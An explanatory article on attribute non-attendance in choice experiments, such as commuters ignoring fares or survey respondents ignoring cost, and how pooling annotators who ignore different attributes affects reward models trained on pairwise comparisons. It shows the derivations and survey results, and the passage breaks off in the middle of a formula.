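# Annotators Who Ignore Different Attributes, and What Reward Models Learn from Them

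## Attributes, choices and reward models

Attribute non-attendance means choosing between options while ignoring one of their features. For example, a traveller might take the fastest train without looking at the fare, or someone might compare two chatbot responses by how well they read without checking the facts in them. Researchers who model choices in transport, health, marketing and environmental economics have studied this behaviour since the mid-2000s, mostly in surveys.

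Ignored attributes matter for artificial intelligence because developers teach language models what people want by asking people to compare responses. Developers usually gather comparisons from many annotators and fit one scoring function, called a reward model, to all the comparisons together. Choice modellers use the same formula to study how people choose train tickets, and they have spent two decades finding out what happens to it when people ignore attributes.

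### One question from a choice experiment

A choice experiment is a survey in which people pick, several times over, between hypothetical options that differ on a handful of attributes. Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026), in *Does fare communication format matter?*, ran one with 1,082 Swiss public-transport passengers, each of whom answered eight questions built around trips they had really taken. The paper illustrates the format with a fictitious passenger whose actual journey left at 08:00, took 60 minutes and cost CHF 43.25:

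| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 06:00 | 08:20 |
| Travel time | 39 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Trains | InterCity | InterRegio, then InterCity |
| Price | CHF 59.20 | CHF 27.00 |

The passenger picks A or B, or says she would not have made the trip by public transport if these were the only options. Option A saves 45 minutes and costs CHF 32.20 more. If she didn't mind the early start or the change of trains, choosing A would suggest that she values an hour of her time at more than about CHF 43. One answer is weak evidence, so the survey repeats the question with other times and prices. Wallimann and colleagues also excluded any question in which one option was faster and cheaper on the same trains, since the answer would not show how a person trades time against money.

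Other fields use the same format. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) uses a medicine with five attributes (efficacy, side effects, dose, administration and price) as its example, and reports that 70% of existing experiments have between three and seven attributes.

### From weights to the logit

To turn such answers into numbers, choice modellers assume that each option $j$ gives a person some utility, which is a weighted sum of its attributes plus noise:

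$$U_j = \beta_1 x_{j1} + \dots + \beta_K x_{jK} + \varepsilon_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j .$$

The weight $\beta_k$ is the change in utility when attribute $k$ increases by one unit. For a fare, it is normally negative. The noise $\varepsilon_j$ represents everything that affects the choice but that the researcher can't observe. In this model, called the random utility model, the person chooses the option with the higher $U$.

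To get probabilities out of it, one has to say how the noise behaves. The common assumption, which Lew and Whitehead, in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, set out in their review of the field, is that each $\varepsilon_j$ comes independently from a Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Write $D = V_A - V_B$. For a given value of $\varepsilon_A$, the person picks A whenever $\varepsilon_B$ falls below $\varepsilon_A + D$. Averaging the chance of that over all values of $\varepsilon_A$, and substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$, gives

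$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\varepsilon + D)}\right) e^{-\varepsilon} \exp\!\left(-e^{-\varepsilon}\right) d\varepsilon = \int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-D})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}} = \sigma(D).$$

That is the two-option logit, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Options of equal utility each have a 0.5 chance of being chosen. The better option's chance rises to 0.73 when its utility is one unit higher, 0.88 at two units and 0.95 at three. These probabilities depend only on the difference in utility, so adding ten to both utilities doesn't change them.

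The size of the noise also sets the unit for measuring the weights. Doubling both a person's noise and their weights would leave their choices unchanged, so analysts can't separate the two from choices alone. They therefore usually fix the noise at a standard size, which makes a hesitant or careless respondent appear to have smaller weights on every attribute.

### The same formula in a reward model

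When the choice is between texts instead of tickets, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response, which was correct, longer and more careful in tone, but the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice. The Swiss researchers could vary time and price separately, but a developer who pairs whatever responses the models produce can't vary correctness, length and tone separately.

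The standard model of these labels gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. With $V$ in place of $r$, it is the logit derived above. Rawat (2026) states this equivalence explicitly in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the logistic curve to the same Gumbel noise.

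To fit a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones, by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all labelled pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose. As Liu and colleagues point out, if the reward is a weighted sum of the network's internal features, this is logistic regression on feature differences, so the last layer's parameters correspond to the $\beta$s. There are far more of them, though. The feature vector of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, has 4,096 entries, and none is labelled "accuracy" or "style", which are analysts' shorthand for patterns spread over many entries.

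The formula does not include the annotator's identity. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting it to a mixed group of annotators therefore assumes that they all share one preference mechanism. Under that assumption, disagreement is only noise around a common judgment. The formula also implies transitivity, meaning that if $y_1$ tends to beat $y_2$ and $y_2$ tends to beat $y_3$, then $y_1$ must tend to beat $y_3$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists transitivity among the model's assumptions that fail in practice.

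A reward model only scores text. To change what a language model writes, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model, in this setting called the policy $\pi$, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the objective is

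$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. With $\tau = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by $e^5$, or about 148. Halpern and colleagues draw the uncomfortable consequence that an error in combining people's judgments which looks minor in the reward model can grow a great deal once a policy optimises against it.

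Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives the reward as $r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss contains only the policy, the reference model and the labels, and developers can minimise it directly. As Rawat notes, DPO still inherits the problem of whose preferences count, because a single implicit reward has to account for everyone's labels in a mixed crowd.

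### Zero, small, negative and random

In this notation, attribute non-attendance is a weight of exactly zero. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) describes it as choosing on only a subset of the attributes. Setting the weight to zero goes back to Hensher, Rose and Greene, who in 2005 asked commuters which attributes they had ignored and then, according to Lew and Whitehead, set each commuter's weights for the ignored attributes to zero.

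The definition depends on behaviour, not motives. An annotator may care a good deal about truth but not have time to look up who governs South Africa. Her weight on accuracy is still zero for that comparison. Whether her zero deserves the same respect as that of someone who doesn't mind errors is a moral question outside the scope of the logit model.

A small weight is hard to distinguish from a zero weight in practice. Suppose an annotator gives style a weight of 1 and compares an accurate but plain response with an inaccurate but polished one. If her weight on accuracy is zero, she prefers the accurate response 26.9% of the time. If it is 0.1, she prefers it 28.9% of the time. She would have to judge roughly 2,000 such pairs before that gap reached two standard errors, whereas the Swiss passengers answered eight questions each. In principle, pairs with larger differences in accuracy would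 separate the two cases, because a large enough difference would sway an annotator with a weight of 0.1 but not one with a weight of zero.

Asking people which attributes they ignored doesn't settle the question either. Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, cite earlier findings that respondents who say they ignored an attribute often still react to it, only less strongly than everyone else. Choice modellers have therefore turned to models that sort people into a few unobserved types (latent-class models) or let attribute weights vary continuously across people (mixed logit).

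Some annotators pay close attention to an attribute but weight it in the opposite direction from others. An annotator who distrusts polished writing might give style a weight of −1, while another gives it +1. A crowd split evenly between the two can look, on average, like a crowd that doesn't care about style. A modeller who rules out opposite weights can also wrongly estimate some people's weights as zero. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) reports that about 23% of its sample were insensitive to waiting time, in a model where longer waits could lower utility or leave it unchanged but never raise it. The paper acknowledges that this restriction may itself have created the group. The 23% is therefore good evidence that people ignored waiting time only if we already believe that nobody prefers longer waits.

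Another case is random answering, in which every attribute has zero weight and the annotator is equally likely to choose either option. Some studies count this as non-attendance. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) uses a simple model with two classes of respondent, one with ordinary weights and one with all weights at zero, and calls the second the non-attendance class. The choices of people in that class would look the same as those of people clicking at random.

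Milder carelessness shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Some reward models allow for this with a reliability parameter for each annotator that multiplies the whole reward difference. Such a parameter can't represent someone who ignores one attribute and attends to the rest. If the weights are 3 on accuracy and 1 on style, multiplying both by any positive number still leaves accuracy counting three times as much as style, so it can't produce the weights of 0 and 1 that describe an annotator who ignores accuracy.

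### Three groups of annotators

An invented population of annotators illustrates these differences. A response's accuracy is 1 if its facts are right and 0 if they are wrong, and its style is 1 if it is polished and 0 if it is plain. Of the annotators, 40% consider both attributes, giving accuracy a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1. Another 40% consider only style, giving it a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0. The remaining 20% consider only accuracy, giving it a weight of 3 and style a weight of 0.

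When annotators compare an accurate plain response with an inaccurate polished one, those who weigh both attributes value the accurate response at 3 and the polished one at 1. The gap is 2, so they prefer the accurate response with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. For those who see only style, the gap is −1 and the probability is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. For those who see only accuracy, the gap is 3 and the probability is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. The table adds two easier comparisons, in which the responses differ on only one attribute.

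| Annotators | Share | Prefer accurate plain to inaccurate polished | Prefer accurate to inaccurate, same style | Prefer polished to plain, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh both (3, 1) | 40% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Style only (0, 1) | 40% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy only (3, 0) | 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

No single kind of pair separates all three groups well. Annotators who weigh both attributes behave exactly like those who ignore style when only accuracy differs, and exactly like those who ignore accuracy when only style differs. On the first pair, the 0.88 for annotators who weigh both is too close to 0.95 to distinguish from a few of one person's answers.

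A developer doesn't see these rows, only a collection of labels, often with very few from any one person. Do real annotators ignore some attributes, or do they only give them little weight? If they do ignore some, what does a single reward function learn from everyone's labels combined? Can anyone identify the groups from such data, and then combine their preferences in a way that is fair to each group?

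## Survey respondents who ignore attributes: how many, and why

In the average published study of non-attendance, about half of the respondents ignore at least one attribute. The figure comes from Daniel Petrolia and Joonghyun Hwang's review of 32 articles, which Hindsley and colleagues summarise. On average, 47% of respondents attended to everything, 42% ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30% ignored cost. These shares add up to more than 100% because the last two groups overlap. If all three averages come from the same articles, about 19% of respondents ignored both cost and another attribute.

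Results varied widely around these averages. Full attendance ranged from 6% of respondents to 100%, and the share who ignored cost ranged from none to 78%. Gonçalves, Lourenço-Gomes and Pinto reviewed 20 environmental studies and, according to Hindsley and colleagues, found that between 60% and 90% of respondents ignored cost, which is at least twice Petrolia and Hwang's average. The two reviews probably covered different studies or counted differently, but Hindsley and colleagues do not try to reconcile them.

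The 32 articles are also unrepresentative, since all of them set out to study non-attendance. Hindsley and colleagues looked at 70 choice experiments published between 2021 and 2025 in six leading journals in environmental and resource economics. Only five analysed non-attendance (7%, although the paper prints 8%). Another eight checked for it briefly, nine mentioned the idea, and 48 did not mention it. Hindsley and colleagues believe that most of these researchers overlooked a real problem, and they may be right. But researchers who suspect that their respondents skipped attributes have more reason to test for non-attendance, so the published averages could overstate how common it is.

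One of the most extreme results comes from Ghana. Lagarde (2012), in *Investigating attribute non-attendance and its consequences in choice experiments*, analysed a survey that asked healthcare providers to choose between pairs of hypothetical scenarios, to find out how far they might resist new clinical guidelines. In the model that allowed for non-attendance, fewer than 3% of them considered every attribute, and most considered only one or two. Allowing for non-attendance changed some of the estimated weights but not the choices that the model predicted. This is possible because a model can predict how many people will choose an option without getting any one person's reasons right. Ignoring non-attendance may therefore matter little to a health ministry that only wants to forecast what its staff will accept, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what the staff care about.

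### What non-attenders do to willingness to pay

Economists usually convert weights into willingness to pay, the amount of money that would exactly offset one more unit of an attribute. In the logit model it is a ratio of two weights:

$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{cost}}}.$$

If an extra acre of wetland adds 0.02 to a person's utility and an extra dollar of tax subtracts 0.001, the person would pay up to $20 for the acre. An error in either weight changes this estimated willingness to pay, and an error in the cost weight changes the estimate for every attribute.

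Hindsley and colleagues illustrate this with a survey about the Sarasota Bay estuary in Florida. Each of the 906 respondents answered four questions, each a choice between current conditions and two management plans. The plans varied in six attributes: the acres of wetland, oyster bed and seagrass added each year, the number of artificial reefs and of new parks, and a one-off tax of between $5 and $350. They first fitted a "naive" model, in which everyone shares the same weights, and then the two-class model described earlier, with ordinary weights in one class and only zeros in the other. The two-class model put 24% of respondents in the class that ignores everything (the paper's table of estimates has 26%).

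In the naive model, the weight on an acre of wetland was 0.0150 and the weight on a dollar of tax was −0.00065, so respondents would pay about $23 for the acre. In the two-class model, the respondents who attend had weights of 0.0181 and −0.00098, which gives about $18. Both weights grew because people with zero weights no longer diluted them, but the tax weight grew by 50% and the wetland weight by only 20%, so the ratio fell. Willingness to pay for oyster beds, seagrass, reefs and parks fell for the same reason, and the drop was between 15% and 20% for every attribute. If all the weights had grown by the same proportion, willingness to pay would not have changed, however many people ignored everything.

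The two-class model fits the choices far better than the naive one, which is good evidence that the respondents were not all alike. The change in willingness to pay is less certain, since for wetlands it is $4.74, which is smaller than the naive estimate's standard error of $6.46. The model also assumes that each person attended to either all six attributes or none. Someone who ignored the tax but cared about oysters has to go into one class or the other, so the 24% is not an estimate of how many people ignored the tax.

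Hindsley and colleagues ran the same comparison on a survey of 485 anglers who had fished off Georgia and the Carolinas. The anglers chose between pairs of charter-boat trips that differed in fee ($400 to $1,400), length, boat size, how many fish of each kind they could keep, and whether they knew the captain's reputation. This time 45% fell into the class that ignores every attribute, and some estimates rose while others fell.

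| Survey | Attribute | Naive model | Two-class model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarasota Bay | One more acre of wetland a year | $23 | $18 | −20% |
| Sarasota Bay | One more ecological park | $124 | $101 | −18% |
| Charter fishing | Captain with a known reputation | $372 | $513 | +38% |
| Charter fishing | One more grouper allowed | $33 | $42 | +27% |
| Charter fishing | One more king mackerel allowed | $22 | $16 | −26% |
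| Charter fishing | Full day instead of half a day | $424 | $338 | −20% |

Four of the seven fishing estimates rose and three fell. The weight on the fee grew by 57%, so an attribute's value rose only if its own weight grew by more than that. The weight on a captain's reputation more than doubled, while the weight on king mackerel grew by 17%. The estimates also became less precise. The standard error for the captain's reputation went from $39 to $85, so the $141 rise is less dramatic than it looks in the table.

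Other researchers have mostly found that naive models overstate willingness to pay. Lew and Whitehead identified ten articles with a clean comparison, and these pointed to overstatement. Overstatement is likely when many people ignore cost. If 30% of respondents ignore cost and nobody ignores wetlands, the naive cost weight will be very roughly 70% of what it should be, and dividing by it will inflate the value of wetlands by about 40%. But this depends on cost being the attribute that people ignore most. Petrolia and Hwang (2019) reanalysed their own surveys on wetlands, coastal habitats and oysters in *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance in Three Previously-Published Choice Studies of Coastal Resources*, and found no consistent pattern in the direction or size of the changes in willingness to pay. Where modelling non-attendance improved the fit, its main benefit was narrower confidence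 intervals. In the fishing survey, the intervals did not narrow.

### Asking people, modelling their choices and tracking their eyes

All the class shares above come from statistical models of people's choices. Researchers can also ask respondents what they ignored, or record where they look. The three methods often produce different results for the same people.

The easiest way to find out which attributes respondents ignored is to ask them, but the answers depend on how one asks. *Mode and Frame Matter* compared ways of running a survey and predicted that trained interviewers would keep people engaged, so that fewer would report skipping attributes. Instead, people on an internet panel were the most likely to say they had considered every attribute. About 11% of them reported ignoring cost, against 24% in another survey mode. Either the internet respondents were more attentive or they were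 less candid, and we can't tell which from their answers.

Asking respondents only once, at the end of a survey, also misses any changes in which attributes they ignore. In a food-choice survey, *Impact of Intra-respondent Variations in Attribute Attendance on Consumer Preference* found that over half of the respondents changed which attributes they said they ignored from one point to another. Researchers can ask after every choice instead, but respondents then learn that the researchers are interested in their attention, which may change how they make the next choice.

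People who say they ignored an attribute often still give it some weight, as earlier findings cited by Hess and Hensher suggested. *Joint Use of Attribute Importance Rankings and Non-attendance Data in Choice Experiments* found that when Lebanese consumers chose food with different safety certificates, attributes they said they had ignored still affected their choices. Including these reports still improved the estimates, and combining them with people's rankings of the attributes improved the estimates further.

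Inferring non-attendance from choices avoids relying on respondents' memory or candour. With $K$ attributes there are $2^K$ possible patterns of attending and ignoring, so a choice experiment with five attributes has 32. The usual latent-class model gives everyone who attends to an attribute the same weight on it, gives everyone else a weight of zero, and estimates what share of people follow each pattern. Critics object that this inflates the rates of non-attendance, because the model may assign a weight of zero to someone who cares only a little about an attribute. The inferred patterns also differ from what people report. In the Sarasota Bay data, accounting for respondents' own statements about what they ignored had no effect on estimated willingness to pay, whereas using the inferred classes lowered it by 15% to 20%.

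Eye tracking is one way to check whether respondents ignore an attribute, since a person can hardly weigh a price she has not seen. Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues tested this with 81 American coffee buyers in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*. Each buyer made eight choices between two packs of coffee, with the option of buying neither. The packs differed in price and in which of four labels they carried: USDA Organic, Fair Trade, Rainforest Alliance and Carbon Footprint. A camera below the screen recorded every fixation, defined as the eyes resting on a spot for at least 80 milliseconds.

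The first difficulty was deciding how many eye fixations count as attending to an attribute. Van Loo and colleagues classed a person as ignoring an attribute if she made fewer than the required number of fixations on it in more than half of her choices. Between 41% and 56% of the buyers ignored each label when the threshold was two fixations, compared with 12% to 23% when it was one. There is little reason to prefer either threshold.

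Van Loo and colleagues then checked whether attributes that people had apparently not looked at still influenced their choices. They found no influence for the Fair Trade and Carbon Footprint labels, but price still mattered to people who had supposedly ignored it, under every definition of ignoring they tried. The eye tracker records only the centre of the visual field, so buyers may have read the price with their peripheral vision. They may also have known roughly what coffee costs. Setting the weights of all "unseen" attributes to zero made the model fit worse than assuming that everybody had attended to every attribute.

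Van Loo and colleagues also compared the eye-tracking results with non-attendance inferred from each buyer's choices. The inference method estimates a range of plausible weights for each buyer and classes an attribute as ignored if the range is wide relative to its average. For Fair Trade, eye tracking identified 33 of the 81 buyers as ignoring the label (with the two-fixation rule), and the inference from choices identified 15. Only eight people were in both groups, when about six would be expected by chance. Hess and Hensher had earlier compared the same kind of inference with people's own reports and also found large mismatches, both in the rates of non-attendance and in who the non-attenders were.

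A figure for the share of people who ignored an attribute means little unless the method is also given. Inference from choices is the most relevant method for reward models, because a developer usually has only labels. It is also the only one of the three methods that directly concerns how much weight people gave an attribute. Eye tracking does not measure this directly, because a person can look at a fact without using it, or use it after a glance that the equipment misses.

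### Saving effort

People may ignore attributes because considering them all is hard work. If so, they should ignore more attributes when there are more to consider. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tracked the eyes of 32 people, mostly staff of an Australian university, while they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. Over eight questions, the number of attributes rose from three to eight for half of the participants and fell from eight to three for the other half. In the two questions with three attributes, 100% and 88% of participants looked at every attribute at least once. In the two questions with eight, 53% and 50% did.

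Part of that decline occurs because longer questions have more attributes to miss. If people had a 92% chance of looking at each attribute, however many there were, 51% would see all eight attributes in the longest questions and 78% would see all three in the shortest. The actual figures for three attributes were higher than 78%, so people did pay less attention to each attribute as the questions got longer, but this drop was smaller than the drop in the share who saw every attribute. The order of the questions made no clear difference, which counts against tiredness as the explanation. The evidence is still fairly limited, because the study had only 32 participants, all highly educated.

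Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, ran two eye-tracking experiments with 109 and 117 participants and found that adding options led people to ignore more attributes. They recommend offering two options instead of four, and two is the number developers usually use when they collect comparisons of AI responses. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* cites an experiment by Yang, Toubia and de Jong in which participants used up to 20% more of the information when it was in their interest to choose as they really would. Real stakes should not make people interested in an attribute they don't care about, which suggests that indifference isn't the only reason people ignore attributes.

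### Not caring

A person may also ignore an attribute because she doesn't care about it. Her choices would look the same if she were ignoring it to save effort. But the difference matters when adding up preferences, because someone who skips an attribute to save effort may value it as much as everyone else does.

In *Decision heuristic or preference?*, Heidenreich and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to distinguish decision heuristics from preferences. They used a survey of managers in Britain's National Health Service responsible for dealing with underperforming doctors. The managers chose between support packages from the National Clinical Assessment Service, a body that helps with such cases. The packages had five attributes: advice, facilitation (such as mediation), behavioural assessment, clinical assessment and cost. Of the managers who replied, 330 had contacted the service before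 and 113 had not.

Heidenreich and colleagues fitted the 32-pattern model separately to managers who had used the advice line and managers who hadn't. Only 5% of the experienced managers considered every attribute, compared with 17% of the others. If people ignore attributes to save effort, we would expect the opposite. Experienced managers don't need to work out what advice would be worth, so the choice should be easier for them and they should ignore fewer attributes.

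Those two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, but the results for single attributes are more convincing. Experienced managers ignored advice much more often (37% against 12%), and the intervals don't overlap. They also ignored facilitation more often (52% against 30%). For clinical assessment, which hardly any of the managers would have experienced, the rates were almost identical, at 34% and 35%. This pattern would be expected if managers had tried the service's advice and been unimpressed. Discussion groups held with 23 other managers before the survey gave similar evidence. Some found the service bureaucratic, and one said of a hypothetical doctor with an alcohol problem, "We would just deal with that internally."

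The result is easy to overstate. It concerns the difference between the two groups, and 83% of the inexperienced managers also ignored something, perhaps to save effort. Heidenreich and colleagues acknowledge that experience may also lead managers to ignore details, if those who handle such cases develop a routine. And because the model gives each manager in a group either the same weight on advice or zero, it may have counted some who valued advice a little as ignoring it.

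Still, the paper shows clearly why the reason matters. Let $s_k$ be the share of people who ignore attribute $k$. If they ignore it to save effort, and would otherwise value it like everyone else, willingness to pay is the usual ratio. If they ignore it because they don't care, their zeros belong in the average:

$$\text{WTP}_k^{\text{effort}} = \frac{\beta_k}{-\beta_{\text{cost}}}, \qquad \text{WTP}_k^{\text{preference}} = \frac{(1-s_k)\,\beta_k}{-(1-s_{\text{cost}})\,\beta_{\text{cost}}}.$$

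Among experienced managers, 72% ignored behavioural assessment and 50% ignored cost. The assessment is worth £35 per clinician employed if they ignored attributes to save effort, but £19 if they did so because they didn't care about them. The full advice service is worth more under the second assumption, £65 rather than £52, because fewer managers ignored advice than ignored cost. Across four sample packages, with both groups of managers combined, values averaged 18% higher under the effort assumption. The figures under both assumptions come from the same choices and fitted model.

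The reasons people give for ignoring attributes vary widely. Heidenreich and colleagues cite a study by Alemu and others of German tourists choosing between Danish fishing sites. Among those who ignored an attribute, the share who said it was unimportant to them ranged from 13% to 84%. Others may ignore a cost to protest having to pay it, or because they don't believe they will be charged.

### Not knowing how to judge

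Some people may care about an attribute and be willing to make an effort, but not understand the attribute well enough to use it. In *Did You Miss Something?*, Sandorf (2018) studied 500 Norwegians who took an online survey about protecting cold-water corals, which few people know much about. The survey began with a nine-minute video on the corals. A later video explained the choices and their four attributes: the size of the protected area, its importance to the fishing and oil industries, its importance as a habitat for fish, and the cost. The software recorded how long each person stayed on each page, so Sandorf could tell who had moved on before a video could have finished. About a quarter had not finished the first video, and 18% had finished neither.

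In Sandorf's model, 66% of those who had watched both videos considered fish habitat, compared with 12% of those who had finished neither. For the size of the area, the figures were 58% and 32%. For cost, they were 67% and 74%, a gap well within the margin of error. People who had missed the explanations seem to have relied on cost, the one attribute that needed no explanation.

Sandorf emphasizes the video about the choices themselves most, but the evidence for that is weaker because only 24 people missed that video and finished the other one. Respondents also weren't assigned the videos at random. Those who skipped both were less likely to have a university degree than the rest and spent about a third less time on the choices, so they may have been saving effort or had little interest in corals to begin with. A better test would withhold the explanation from a random half of the respondents.

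Sandorf first fitted a model in which people could differ in how randomly they chose, but not in which attributes they ignored. It put 41% of those who had finished neither video in a class that chose almost at random, compared with 11% of those who had watched both. When the model also allowed people to ignore attributes, that difference disappeared and the fit was much better. A reward model with only a reliability parameter for each annotator would have treated many of these respondents as careless about everything, even though most of them were paying attention to the cost.

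## Rail commuters: ignoring an attribute or caring little about it

The high rates of non-attendance among Ghanaian healthcare providers and British health service managers come from latent-class models that fix the weight of an ignored attribute at zero. *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance* (Yoo, 2012) uses simulated examples to argue that such models can classify low weights as zeros. In 2013, Hess and colleagues tested this objection on real respondents by fitting five models to each of three travel surveys. In one survey, the estimated share of commuters who ignored the fare was 44% in one model and zero in another.

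### Ten choices by 368 commuters

That survey ran online in Britain in early 2010. The 368 rail and bus commuters each made ten choices among three trips, one of which was their usual trip. The trips differed in travel time, fare, how often the commuter would have to stand, how often the train or bus would run late, how long the average delay would last, and whether a free text-message service would warn of delays.

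With three options, the logit gives option $j$ a probability of $e^{V_j}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V}$ over all three. The plain version has one weight per attribute for the whole sample. To let people ignore attributes, modellers give each person an attendance pattern $a = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$, a list with a one for every attribute the person considers and a zero for every attribute she ignores. Her weight on attribute $k$ is then $a_k\beta_k$. Six attributes allow $2^6 = 64$ patterns. If $\pi_a$ is the share of people with pattern $a$, the probability of the whole series of choices $y_{n1}, \dots, y_{nT}$ that person $n$ made is

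$$L_n = \sum_a \pi_a \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_{nt} \mid a_1\beta_1, \dots, a_K\beta_K).$$

For each pattern, the model calculates how likely someone with that pattern would be to make all ten of this commuter's choices. It then averages these probabilities according to how common each pattern is. The software estimates the weights and shares that make the whole sample's choices most probable. Hess and colleagues call this a confirmatory latent-class model, because the modeller decides in advance that one of the two weights is zero. "Zero-class model" is a simpler name for it.

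Estimating a separate share for each of 64 patterns takes 63 parameters, which is a lot to ask of 368 people. Hess and colleagues therefore assumed that ignoring one attribute makes a person neither more nor less likely to ignore another. With $s_k$ for the share who ignore attribute $k$, the share with any given pattern becomes

$$\pi_a = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-s_k)^{a_k}\, s_k^{\,1-a_k},$$

and only six parameters remain. They report that this made the fit slightly worse and the estimates more stable. The assumption can still misdescribe who ignores what. In the three-group example, 40% of annotators ignore accuracy, 20% ignore style and nobody ignores both. If the two kinds of ignoring were independent, those rates would imply that 8% ignore both and that 32% judge on style alone, when the true share is 40%.

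The zero-class model implies that 44% of the commuters ignored the fare, 53% ignored the travel time, and between 74% and 81% ignored each of the other four attributes. The model assumes that people ignore each attribute independently, so multiplying the shares who considered each one gives the share who considered all six. That is fewer than one person in a thousand, so probably nobody in the sample. Hess and colleagues thought these rates of ignoring attributes were too high to be realistic.

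### How a low weight becomes a zero

The zero-class model could mistake a commuter who cares a little about money for one who ignores fares. Suppose a commuter has a fare weight of −0.85 per pound and chooses between pairs of trips that are identical except that one costs £1 more. She will pick the cheaper trip 70% of the time, so perhaps seven times out of ten. The model can assign her a weight of either zero or −8.62, the estimate for commuters who attend to fares. Someone with a weight of −8.62 would pick the more expensive trip about once in 5,500 choices, so picking it three times out of ten would be practically impossible. With a weight of zero, each choice would be a coin toss, and her ten choices would be about 170 million times more probable. Even if she had picked the cheaper trip nine times out of ten, her choices would be about five times more probable with a weight of zero than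 with −8.62.

An estimate closer to zero than −8.62 would fit her better, but it would fit the most fare-conscious commuters worse. When people's weights are widely spread, the model may fit best by assigning a large weight to some people and zero to everyone whose weight is small.

Hess and colleagues checked this by estimating both weights, instead of fixing one at zero:

$$L_n = \sum_a \pi_a \prod_{t=1}^{T} P\big(y_{nt} \mid a_k\beta_k^{\text{high}} + (1-a_k)\beta_k^{\text{low}} \text{ for each } k\big).$$

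The estimated weight on the fare was −11.68 per pound for 48% of commuters and −0.85 for the other 52%. If nearly half of the commuters really ignored the fare, the smaller weight should be close to zero, but it is more than five standard errors away. The smaller weights on all the other attributes (travel time, crowding, and the frequency and average length of delays) also differed from zero, except the one on the text-message service.

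This is good evidence that at least some commuters in the low group took the fare into account, but others may have ignored it. A mix of people with a weight of zero and people with a weight of −1.7 could also produce an estimate of −0.85, and Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the two-value model can hide non-attendance in this way.

### Letting weights vary continuously

Two values are still very few for 368 people. A mixed logit gives each person her own weights, drawn from a distribution $f$ whose shape parameters $\Omega$ the modeller estimates:

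$$L_n = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_{nt} \mid \beta)\, f(\beta \mid \Omega)\, d\beta.$$

The integral plays the same role as the sum over patterns, but it covers a continuous range of weights instead of a short list. It has no exact solution, so the software approximates it using 250 random draws of the weight for each commuter and attribute.

The form of distribution the modeller chooses affects how many people seem to ignore an attribute. The usual choice, a normal distribution, extends on both sides of zero. If fare weights had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of people would have positive weights, meaning that they prefer higher fares. The modeller may need a wide spread to represent people who care a great deal about fares, but that spread can also give some of the others positive weights.

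Hess and colleagues used a lognormal distribution instead. For an undesirable attribute such as fare, the weight is

$$\beta_k = -e^{\mu_k + \sigma_k z},$$

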